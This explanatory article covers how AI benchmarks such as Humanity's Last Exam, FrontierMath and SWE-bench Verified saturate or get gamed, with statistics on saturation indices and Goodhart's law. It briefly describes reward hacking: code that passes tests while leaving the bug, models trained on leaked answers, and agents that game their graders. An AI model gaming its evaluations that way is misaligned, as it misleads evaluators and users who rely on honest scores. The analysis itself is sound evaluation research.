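# How AI benchmarks become saturated and gamed: Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified

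## What AI benchmarks are and how long they last

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. The tasks may involve answering exam questions, solving mathematics problems or fixing faults in real software. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and reply with text or computer code.

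Benchmarks become less useful as models improve, because the best models all score near the top of the scale and their scores no longer distinguish them. Researchers call this saturation. Scores can also rise for reasons that have little to do with ability, for instance because the answers were in a model's training data. Three benchmarks from 2024 and 2025 show both problems: Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of expert academic questions; FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems; and SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to existing software.

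### Tasks, graders and scores

In the simplest design, which HLE uses, the tasks are questions and the makers write an answer key, a list of reference answers. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe the exam in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The exam has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, who supplied an answer and a written solution with each one. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, and the rest require a short exact answer. A correct answer can take several forms, such as a decimal or a fraction, so a second language model (OpenAI's o3-mini) compares each reply with the key. The program, model or person that decides whether a task was done is called the grader.

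FrontierMath has a stricter grader. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) explain in *FrontierMath* that every answer is a whole number or another mathematical object, such as a matrix, that a short program can check exactly. The answers are large or intricate enough that a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. Because the program checks only the final answer, a model earns full credit for a correct result even if its reasoning was faulty.

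*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes how the benchmark uses tests to grade a model's code. Each task starts from a real problem report on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the change that a person later made to fix the problem. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the human fix, which researchers call the gold patch, or the tests that came with it. After the model writes its own change, the grader runs two groups of tests. Those that failed because of the bug must now pass, and those that passed before must still pass. A change that meets both conditions counts as a solution even if it looks nothing like the gold patch or introduces a new bug that the tests do not cover.

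For this kind of work, a model needs tools to search, open and edit files. The software that provides these tools, along with memory and instructions, is called the scaffold. A published score depends on both the model and the scaffold, and the scaffold can make a large difference. Brand and Denain cite results for OpenAI's GPT-4o of 23% with one scaffold and 33.2% with another.

The score is usually the percentage of tasks solved, so each task's weight depends on the size of the set. One question is worth 0.04 points in HLE, and one repair is worth 0.2 points in SWE-bench Verified. Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, has 43 problems. Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the benchmark, has published two of them. In a score based on the other 41, each problem is worth 2.4 points.

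A leaderboard ranks models by score. Some leaderboards come from benchmark makers, and others from firms that run many benchmarks and combine the results into an index. Developers also test their own models and publish the scores.

### Who uses the scores

Developers use benchmark scores to introduce new models. OpenAI announced its September 2026 model in *GPT-6 Astra*, which states near the top that the model "saturates FrontierMath Tier 4" and later compares its scores with competitors' in tables.

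Buyers more often see benchmark scores combined into a single index. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, builds its index from nine benchmarks and lists it beside price and speed. Its page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* covers Anthropic's strongest generally available model, which ranks first of 74 with an index score of 65. The model costs $26.54 per task on average and takes 44 minutes, against a median of about 13 minutes for comparable models. A customer can use such a page to decide whether a few more points are worth the money.

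Researchers and policymakers want a common way to measure the pace of progress, and *Humanity's Last Exam* gives this as the exam's purpose. Safety teams use evaluations for a narrower purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate evaluations for judging whether a model has reached the levels the company calls High and Critical in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Those levels determine which safeguards a model needs, so a misleading score there could do more harm than a wrong leaderboard ranking.

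Developers have good reason to raise a benchmark score that customers, rivals and the press all watch. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, observes that raising scores is expensive, but that the field has much clearer methods for doing so than for designing meaningful tests. Raising scores is easier on a public benchmark because anyone can study the tasks.

Evaluators have come to expect this. HLE lists models released after the exam's publication separately, because their developers had access to the questions. It also keeps a held-out set of unpublished questions to compare a model's scores on exposed and unexposed material. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of private material in its index to 40% and said it did so to prevent gaming. By late October, it had raised the weight to 60% (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

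### MMLU, MATH, GSM8K and GPQA

Four older benchmarks show how quickly a hard test can become easy. Today's leading models score far above the early results on all four.

Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding) in September 2020. It consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, so random guessing scores about 25%. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored about 44%. By 2024 the best models scored above 90%, according to Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page that traces how one reasoning benchmark replaced another.

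Largely the same group released MATH in March 2021, with 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model in their paper solved 6.9%. In October 2021 OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 word problems at the level of primary and lower secondary school. OpenAI's best system at the time reached roughly 55%, and only by generating many candidate solutions and having a second trained model choose among them. GPT-4, also from OpenAI, scored 92% on GSM8K in March 2023, seventeen months after the benchmark appeared. MATH lasted longer, but in November 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues reported that top models exceeded 90% on both.

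Rein and colleagues released GPQA in November 2023 as an attempt at a more durable benchmark. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that skilled non-experts could not answer reliably even with a web search. GPT-4's best score was 39%, while experts in the relevant field scored 65%. Developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. In OpenAI's September 2026 table, six models from three companies score between 92.6% and 96.0% on this subset, so the highest and lowest scores differ by about seven questions. Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond from its index that month because it considered the benchmark saturated.

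Scores on GSM8K passed 90% about a year and a half after its publication, while those on MMLU and MATH took up to four years. GPQA Diamond stayed in the Artificial Analysis index until almost three years after its release. Codesota gives a shorter figure of one to two years at the frontier for each benchmark in its lineage. Part of the difference depends on which event is counted as the end of a benchmark's life. A test can lose most of its value well before it is retired, and Artificial Analysis acknowledges that it held back changes to keep its index stable through several major model launches.

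High scores on the older tests prompted researchers to write harder ones. "Humanity's Last Exam" cites scores above 90% on MMLU as the reason for a new exam, and "FrontierMath" cites high scores on GSM8K and MATH.

### The three main cases

To make Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) difficult, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI had contributors try each question on several leading models. Only questions that the models failed went on to human review. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions, which reviewers then narrowed down. The two organizations acknowledge that this method partly explains the low scores at launch, and they warn against reading much into small changes in scores near zero.

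OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 for a different purpose, to provide a cleaner subset of SWE-bench, a larger collection that Jimenez and colleagues had released in 2023. Three annotators checked each candidate task for a clear description and fair tests, and this filter removed more than two-thirds of the candidates. The annotators estimated that an experienced engineer who knew the code could finish about 90% of the remaining tasks in under an hour.

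The table compares the three benchmarks. The newest scores for HLE and FrontierMath come from developers' own pages (Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and OpenAI's Astra announcement). The highest SWE-bench Verified score comes from a table in the trade publication R&D World (2026), which took it from an Anthropic system card.

| | Humanity's Last Exam | FrontierMath | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
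| Maker | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Epoch AI, with funding from OpenAI | OpenAI, from the earlier SWE-bench |
| Size | 2,500 questions | 338 problems: 295 in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4 | 500 tasks from 12 Python projects |
| Kind of task | Closed-ended academic questions in over 100 subjects | Original mathematics problems that take experts hours or days | Repairs and small changes to existing software |
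| Grader | A language model, using an answer key | A program that checks the final answer | Software tests, run on the changed code |
| Public or private | Public, with a separate private set | 12 problems public, the rest private, though OpenAI has access to many | Public |
| Score at launch | 2.7% to 8.5%, five models (early 2025) | Under 2%, best of six models (November 2024) | 33.2%, GPT-4o (August 2024) |
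| Best score now | 74.2% with tools, Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 97.6% on Tier 4, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 95.5%, Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) |
| Source of best score | Anthropic | OpenAI | R&D World |

The two rows of scores are better evidence that models improved than of how much they improved. The models tested on HLE at launch had only a prompt, whereas Claude Fable 5.2 also had tools. The highest HLE score without tools in the R&D World table is 59.0%, for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. The FrontierMath launch figure predates Tier 4, an especially difficult extension that Epoch AI added later, so models have improved more than the two percentages suggest.

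A "private" benchmark may still be visible to some developers. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes who had access earlier in 2026, when the benchmark was slightly larger. OpenAI, which had funded the benchmark, could see all 290 problems then in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them, as well as 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems with their solutions. Epoch AI held out the rest. Other developers could see almost none of the benchmark.

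Developers have begun to drop two of the three benchmarks. OpenAI's September table has no row for SWE-bench Verified, and Anthropic's November table omits both SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath. Anthropic's table still includes HLE, which continues to separate models. GPT-6 Astra, which solved nearly all of FrontierMath's Tier 4, has 57.2% on HLE in that table, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. But Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original HLE among its legacy evaluations, beside GPQA Diamond and a 500-problem version of MATH. The firm instead uses HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions that it introduced in October 2026, about 21 months after HLE first appeared.

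### What can raise a score

Several causes could explain a rise from 8% to 74%, and more than one may contribute. The simplest is that newer models are better at the kind of task in the benchmark.

Leaked answers can produce the same rise in scores. A model's training data may have included test questions or answers, which researchers call training contamination, or a model with web access may find them online during the test, which is search-time contamination. A model can also get a high score without doing the intended task, for example by writing code that passes the tests but leaves the bug in place. This is grader gaming, which much of the literature calls reward hacking.

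Selection happens later, when a developer that has tested a model on many benchmarks and under many settings chooses which results to publish. The developer is more likely to publish the favorable ones.

A test may also change. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, the makers removed errors reported by the public and questions that a web search could easily answer before finalizing the exam at 2,500 questions in April 2025. Scores stayed about the same. Epoch AI issued a corrected version of FrontierMath in June 2026, after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a consultancy, reports that all scores rose but the models' ranking stayed broadly the same.

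## When a benchmark counts as saturated

People often call a benchmark saturated without saying which scores count as saturation. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) examines 3,765 benchmarks for language and image models. It reports that many came close to saturation quickly, but gives no numerical test for saturation. Researchers have since used several tests, which can give different results for the same benchmark.

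The simplest criterion for saturation is a fixed score. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which fits growth curves to scores from 2020 to 2025, sets it at 90%. SWE-bench Verified is already saturated by that rule, since *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) puts the best scores on it at 96% to 97% in mid-2026. However, the same paper predicts that saturation is still up to a year away.

Others judge saturation by comparing models with people. MMLU scores passed the estimated level of human experts, 89.8%, when OpenAI's o1 reached 91.8% in late 2024. But a benchmark can remain useful after models overtake people, as GPQA Diamond did. Many benchmarks also have no human score, and researchers measure human performance inconsistently.

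*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, calls a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark appears to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. Stagnation can end when a new kind of model appears. Conference slides with the same title (Akhtar and Reuel, 2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example.

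This definition concerns only the top of the ranking, and a benchmark that no longer separates the best models may still be useful for weaker ones. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) describes a test of knowledge about Taiwan whose makers chose questions of middling difficulty for the models available on August 24, 2026. Newer models made that choice outdated within about six weeks, but the 108 models tested still scored between 0% and 91.6%, with a median of 45.4%. For this reason, *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) scores a benchmark's power to separate models and its resistance to saturation separately. HumanEval and MBPP, two older sets of short programming tasks, still separate models to some extent but have little resistance to saturation.

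### Error bars on a score

Whether two scores are "statistically alike" depends on how much they would vary by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set that someone could have written. Another sample would give a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For tasks marked right or wrong, with s as the share solved and n as the number of tasks, it is:

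SE = √(s(1 − s) / n)

A score of 80.9% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives the margin for a 95% confidence interval, which runs from 77.5% to 84.3%. The standard error of the gap between two models' scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. If the gap is less than 1.96 times its standard error, chance could plausibly explain it.

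In OpenAI's September table, for example, the six models' GPQA Diamond scores span 3.4 points. The standard error of that gap is 2.3 points, so a difference would need to reach about 4.6 points to be statistically significant. Even the first and last of the six can't be statistically distinguished. On HLE, by contrast, the 17-point gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra is about 13 standard errors.

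The simple formula assumes that the questions are independent, which is often untrue. DROP, a reading test, asks many questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of them wrong. When Miller allowed for this grouping, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. SWE-bench Verified may have a similar problem, because its 500 repairs come from only 12 software projects.

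Two other methods reduce the error. The first is to run each question several times and average the results. Miller calculates that, in an example where difficulty is evenly spread, two runs cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four runs cut it by half. The second is to compare two models question by question. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so some of the luck in the choice of questions affects both scores equally and cancels out when the scores are subtracted. For example, if two models score 80.9% and 78.0% on the same 500 tasks and their results are treated as independent, the gap has a standard error of 2.6 points, and the 2.9-point difference could easily be chance. If their results have a correlation of 0.7, the standard error falls to 1.4 points and the difference is barely statistically significant. Published tables usually give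 only the total scores, so readers cannot make this comparison.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues turn the ordinary comparison of two scores into an index between 0 and 1, where 1 means the top models are indistinguishable. They compare the scores of the first and fifth models on a leaderboard. The calculation has five steps, shown here for a benchmark of 500 tasks with a top score of 80.9% and a fifth score of 78.0%.

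1. Replace the number of tasks, n, with a smaller "effective" number, n to the power 0.5. The square root of 500 is about 22.4.
2. Find the standard error of each score, using the effective number in place of n. This gives 8.3 points for the first model and 8.8 for the fifth.
3. Combine them into the standard error of the gap, √(8.3² + 8.8²), which is about 12.1 points.
4. Divide the gap by its standard error to get the normalized range, R. Here R = 2.9 / 12.1 = 0.24.
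5. Calculate the index as exp(−R²). Here it is 0.94.

An index of 0.9 or more counts as very high saturation, 0.7 to 0.9 as high, 0.3 to 0.7 as moderate, 0.01 to 0.3 as low, and anything less as very low. The example therefore has very high saturation.

Most of that result comes from the first step. With the same scores and all 500 tasks in the formula, the standard error of the gap is 2.6 points, R is 1.14 and the index is 0.28, which counts as low.

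Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root of each benchmark's size because their benchmarks range from a few dozen tasks to several hundred thousand. With the true sizes, the largest benchmarks would have tiny standard errors and would almost never count as saturated. The square root is a practical way to compare benchmarks on one scale, but it is not necessarily a good estimate of the noise in any one of them. DROP's 9,622 questions are strongly grouped, but they are still equivalent to about 1,000 independent questions, while the square root would reduce them to 98.

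Akhtar and colleagues calculate the index for five benchmarks in an appendix to their preprint. The last column of the table shows the index recalculated with the full number of tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Gap between first and fifth, in points | Index with square root of n | Index with full n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
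| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 (high) | below 0.01 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 (moderate) | below 0.01 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 (low) | below 0.01 (very low) |

The five benchmarks are in the same order in both columns, but their labels are very different. MATH-500, where the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, is labelled very high saturation in the first column and low in the second.

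A sensitivity test in the conference paper shows the same pattern across all 60 benchmarks. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full n, the ranking of benchmarks changed little, with a correlation of 0.92 between the old and new rankings, but only 11 benchmarks (18.3%) kept the same label. When they used the third model instead of the fifth, 48.3% kept the same label. The researchers conclude that the ordering is stable, and the figures support this. The number of saturated benchmarks is much less stable because it depends on where each benchmark falls relative to a fixed cutoff.

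The labels also fit poorly with the ordinary significance test. On LiveCodeBench, the gap between the first and fifth models is about 2.9 standard errors when calculated from all 1,000 tasks. That is normally enough to tell two models apart, yet the index puts the benchmark in the high group. With the square root, even the 11.4-point gap on HLE is less than 1.96 standard errors, although the preprint describes HLE as still separating models strongly. The index is more useful for ranking benchmarks than for deciding whether two models differ.

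Another weakness is that the researchers use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling. The definition requires scores near the ceiling, but this choice automatically puts the top model there, so the formula measures only how tightly the scores cluster. LiveBench has a higher index than MATH-500, although its leading models score only about 79%. The first results on FrontierMath, where every model solved less than 2% of the problems, would also have counted as highly saturated. For a set of 290 problems, a top score of 2% and a fifth-highest score of zero give an index of 0.71, which is in the high saturation range.

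Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that low clusters of scores may reflect stagnation rather than saturation, and that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. A cluster at 79% could mean the models share a weakness that later ones will overcome. It could also mean they have reached the effective ceiling, the highest score an honest solver could get, because the remaining questions have wrong answers in the key. Someone has to inspect the failed questions to find out.

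### Results for 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 reports that major AI developers had published between January 2022 and November 2025. For their study, they kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards, then added others, such as tests in several languages, to fill gaps. A team of 23 people recorded the properties of each benchmark.

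Of the final 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The count would be lower with the full n, since a larger effective size always lowers the index when scores differ. The count also includes any benchmark where scores have merely stagnated. "Nearly half" therefore reasonably describes the share of leaderboards where the top models score close together by this measure, but it overestimates the share of tests that models have mastered.

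Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Of those less than two years old, 42.9% were in the top two groups, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own. Age had one of the most consistent effects in a regression that included nine kinds of property, but with only 60 benchmarks, such a model can fit the data closely without identifying the causes.

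The researchers suggest that repeated exposure saturates a benchmark, as developers keep optimizing for the same tasks. Their evidence for this is mixed. After they controlled for age, neither a benchmark's citations nor the number of developer reports that used it was significantly linked to saturation. If exposure were the main cause, heavily used benchmarks should saturate faster than rarely used ones of the same age. Models also improve every year, which would make older tests easier even if no developer had seen them. The researchers say their analysis does not directly identify the mechanism.

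Test size was the other consistent factor, with larger benchmarks less saturated. Part of this effect is built into the index, because its formula includes the number of tasks, n. If the worked example had 10,000 tasks instead of 500 and the same scores, its index would fall from 0.94 to 0.77. The correlation therefore adds little evidence for the advice to build larger tests, though the advice is sound because more tasks make small differences easier to detect.

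Benchmarks written by experts resisted saturation better than crowdsourced ones of similar age. ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, remained unsaturated after years of use. Expert authorship could plausibly explain the difference, since experts can write harder questions, but the comparison involves only 24 expert-written benchmarks and 18 crowdsourced ones, and the crowdsourced group is older on average. The researchers say only that expert design "may improve robustness to saturation."

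#### Private test sets

The study found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones. Akhtar and Reuel's slides list the protective effect of private tests under "Myth Busting", but only eight of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to show that the effect is a myth.

Eight private benchmarks are too few to reliably detect even a large benefit from secrecy. If only one of them had been saturated, against 28 of the 52 public ones, the rates would have been 13% and 54%. Yet Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives a p-value of 0.053 for that difference, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The researchers also compared the full range of index values, which uses more of the data, but they could still have missed a real benefit of moderate size.

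The finding is also easy to misread, because keeping questions private is meant to stop models from learning the answers in advance, not to stop them from improving at the task. A private benchmark that becomes saturated because models have improved has still served its purpose. Most of FrontierMath was private, and its hardest tier still became saturated. A held-out set like the one for HLE can help to show whether keeping questions private prevents inflated scores, but an index based on the gap between the scores of the first- and fifth-ranked models cannot.

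### Mastery and lost resolution

Saturation can be a good sign. If a benchmark fairly tests a clearly defined skill and the leading models all score near its true ceiling, they have probably mastered that skill. Akhtar and colleagues therefore call saturation a neutral phenomenon. A company that needs software to solve school arithmetic problems doesn't need a harder test and can choose among the models on price.

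Converging scores are a problem when the models still differ in ways that matter. The test may have too few questions to detect the difference, or it may leave out the tasks that would reveal it. A single average can also hide opposite strengths, as when one model is better at algebra and another at geometry.

The scoring rule can also hide differences. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, which looks like saturation. But the paper also measured how often a model succeeded consistently across a group of four related questions and over repeated attempts. On that measure the same five models scored 80.5% to 92.4%, averaging 85.8%.

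Some of this drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 96% of the time will get four independent answers all correct about 85% of the time, and one that is right 98% of the time will do so about 92% of the time. The stricter rule therefore magnifies errors already in the ordinary score. It is still useful to anyone who needs a model to be right every time, and it separates five models that had seemed almost identical. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, which also gives developers a specific weakness to work on.

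A high score is harder to interpret when the benchmark has known faults. Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 40 had documented problems, including leaked questions, wrong answers and ambiguous tasks. One was MATH-500, for which Akhtar and colleagues list both contamination and scores of 98% and 99%. Its leading models may have learned to solve the problems, seen some of the answers, or both. Akhtar and Reuel regard saturation on a flawed benchmark as the worst case, because regulators and others may believe it has settled a question about a model's abilities.

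## Goodhart's law applied to test scores

It is unclear whether the leading models on MATH-500 learned mathematics or saw the answers, which is an example of a wider problem. When people choose a measurement because it tracks something they care about and then try to raise it, it tracks that thing less well. Economists and social scientists described this in the 1970s, and it is now usually called Goodhart's law.

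### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Charles Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England in the early 1970s, when central banks hoped to control inflation by controlling the amount of money in the economy. Research at the Bank had found a stable relationship between money, incomes and interest rates, but it broke down within a couple of years. In 1975 Goodhart concluded that any regular pattern in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes."

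The law concerns real relationships, not coincidences. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives the example of wedding rings. Ring sales might predict births a year or so later, because many couples buy rings, marry and then have children. But a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would probably fail, since people can marry and have children without rings. The relationship depended on customs at the time of data collection. Similarly, a benchmark may track ability among models whose developers ignored it but not among models trained to score well on it.

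The American social scientist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion from studies of public programs. He wrote that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor." One of his examples closely resembles training contamination. In Texarkana, private contractors taught struggling pupils for a fee that depended on the pupils' test gains, and an outside evaluator found that the contractors were teaching the answers to questions on the final test. The contractors replied that higher scores on that test were the agreed goal. Campbell thought such tests could be good indicators when teachers aimed at general competence, but not when the scores became the goal.

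The best-known version of the law comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper second-class degree, which becomes a poorer measure of individual students as more of them are expected to get one. This resembles saturation more than cheating, because the students may have earned their degrees. Strathern's wording is also more absolute than that of Goodhart, who wrote only that a regularity will "tend to" collapse.

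### Scores as proxies

*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) argues that any metric is only a proxy for what one cares about. It describes a study of which facts in a medical record best predict a stroke. Several of the strongest predictors, such as an accidental injury or a colonoscopy, made no medical sense. The records showed who had been diagnosed with a stroke, which depended partly on who went to the doctor, so the model had largely learned to identify people who used a lot of health care.

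A test is valid for an ability to the extent that differences in its scores reflect differences in that ability. Validity therefore depends on what someone claims the score shows. SWE-bench Verified may be a valid test of small repairs to a dozen Python projects but a much less valid test of software engineering, which also includes deciding what to build. Adding more questions would narrow the error bars around a score but would not change what the score measures.

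Validity also depends on who takes the test and how they prepared. Thomas and Uminsky cite essay-grading software, used in at least 22 US states, that relies mainly on features such as sentence length, vocabulary and spelling. These may be reasonable signs of good writing in an ordinary student's essay. But programs that string sophisticated words into gibberish also get high marks, because their output has the same features.

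### The four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy when the collapse is caused by optimization. For benchmarks, the goal is ability and the proxy is the score. The paper distinguishes four forms of the effect, which often occur together. In the simplest version of its model, a person who cannot observe the goal directly keeps only the options whose proxy value exceeds some threshold.

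Regressional Goodhart means that selecting for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. For example, the model at the top of a leaderboard is likely to be both capable and lucky in which questions were chosen. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental form of Goodhart's law because it affects every inexact measure.

In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the proxy to values where its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds. People may have relied on a simplified relationship that was accurate only in the range they had observed. Or the relationship itself may change beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low at speeds above its design limit. On a benchmark with mistakes in its answer key, a model that already gets every correctly keyed question right can raise its score only by giving the same wrong answers as the key.

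Causal Goodhart occurs when an action taken to raise the proxy changes the proxy's relationship with the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a class that takes two tests with correlated scores. If the teacher trains general test-taking skills, one of the traits linking the scores changes, and the correlation will probably fall. Similarly, practice with the multiple-choice format can raise a model's score on a science exam without teaching it any science. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of systems that learn to predict the quality of a model's answers, gives another example. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, such a system may learn to reward length, and a model trained to raise its predicted scores will write longer answers that are no better.

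In adversarial Goodhart, another party pursuing its own goals breaks the relationship between a measure and what it is meant to track. Manheim and Garrabrant give the possibly legendary example of colonial India, where the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. A developer responds to a similar incentive when it trains a model on leaked test questions because customers compare scores on that test. The model itself can also be the adversary. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" judged the models of 2022 too weak to manipulate a measure deliberately but expected that this could change, and agents have since learned to game their graders.

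*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to Garrabrant's earlier version of the list, objects to two of the four categories. It argues that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that "regressional" does not seem to be what the original law was about. The first objection is fair, since an adversary works by producing one of the other three effects, so the label identifies who caused the problem but not how. The second is also right about the history, because the regressional effect occurs even when nobody has prepared for the test, as the top scorer is still likely to have been lucky. But the regressional category is useful for judging benchmarks because it shows how much of a lead should disappear even when everyone has been honest.

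### How much ability a lead implies

The simplest model of a benchmark score is

M = G + error

where M is the score and G is the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure, on the same scale. The error is everything else that moves the score. It includes the luck of the questions, but also leaked answers and practice with the format, so it can be much larger than the standard errors in the previous section.

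Suppose that ability and error both follow normal distributions, the familiar bell curve, and are unrelated to each other. A model that scores above average probably has above-average ability and a favorable error. The expected lead in ability is then

lead in score × var(G) / (var(G) + var(error))

where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from ability.

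If ability has a standard deviation of 10 points and error has one of 5, their variances are 100 and 25, so ability accounts for 100/125, or 0.8, of the variance in scores. A 10-point lead in score then implies an expected 8-point lead in ability. If the error also has a standard deviation of 10 points, the fraction falls to 100/200, and the same lead in score implies an expected lead of only 5 points in ability. In both cases the model with the higher score is still probably the more able one, but its expected lead in ability is smaller than its lead in score.

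Saturation makes the shrinkage worse because the best models' abilities vary less while the error stays about the same. Suppose the leading models' abilities have a standard deviation of only 2 points on a 500-task benchmark, and the only error comes from the chance selection of questions, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. The expected difference in ability between two models is then about 0.55 times the difference in their scores, so a 3-point lead implies an expected difference of less than 2 points.

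Ability and error may also be related. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive a version of the fraction that allows for this:

(var(G) + cov) / (var(G) + var(error) + 2cov)

Here cov is the covariance between ability and error, which is positive when more capable models tend to have more favorable errors. That could happen if the companies with the best models also work hardest on their benchmark scores. If ability has a standard deviation of 10, error has a standard deviation of 5, and their correlation is 0.5, a 10-point lead implies about 7 points of ability. If the correlation is −0.5, the same lead implies the full 10 points, because weaker models' scores now tend to be more inflated and a stronger model has to overcome that inflation to lead.

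### When the highest scorers are not the ablest

The shrinking lead is a fairly mild problem, but that assumes errors follow a bell curve, where very large ones almost never happen. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies what happens when large errors are more common. It keeps the equation M = G + error, selects a top fraction of candidates by score, and examines whether score and goal still correlate within that group.

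If the errors are normally distributed, the correlation falls toward zero very slowly as selection becomes stricter. When the standard deviation of the error is a quarter of that of ability, the paper's rule of thumb is that this starts to matter when about one candidate in 3,000 is selected, and few leaderboards have that many models.

The result is different when the error has a thicker tail than ability, meaning extreme errors are more common than extreme ability. A very high score is then more likely to come from a huge error than from great ability. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that score and ability can even be negatively correlated among the top scorers.

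This is because, under a power law (a type of distribution with thick tails), an error that exceeds a high threshold tends to exceed it by an amount proportional to the threshold. A weak candidate needs a larger error than a strong one to reach the top group, and so tends to overshoot the cutoff by more. In one example, ability runs from 0 to 1, the top group starts at a score of 2, and the probability density of an error falls with the fourth power of its size. Among candidates who reach the top group, those with an ability of 0.8 score 2.6 on average, while those with an ability of 0.2 score 2.9.

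Benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, so their errors cannot follow a power law indefinitely, but a few very large errors can have a similar effect. If twenty models would score between 40% and 70% without access to the answers, but two of the weakest were trained on a leaked answer key and score 95%, those two rank at the top. The ranking of the other eighteen may still be accurate.

Even a high overall correlation between measure and goal may not prevent this. For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that selecting more strictly than the top 14% can be counterproductive even with a correlation of 0.99. A customer who picks the first of 74 models on a leaderboard selects the top 1.4%, which by the same rule would require a correlation of about 0.9999. They also simulated a content recommendation system whose measure underestimated how addictive the content was. Across 100,000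 versions of the system, the correlation between measure and goal was 0.8. The version that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the highest goal score among all versions was 56,539.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not offer the simulation as strong evidence that this happens in practice. They also prove the opposite result when ability has the thicker tail. Stricter selection then makes the score an excellent guide to ability, because the most extreme scores come mostly from extreme ability. Whether benchmarks resemble either case is an empirical question, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in real metrics.

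### Strong, weak and benign forms

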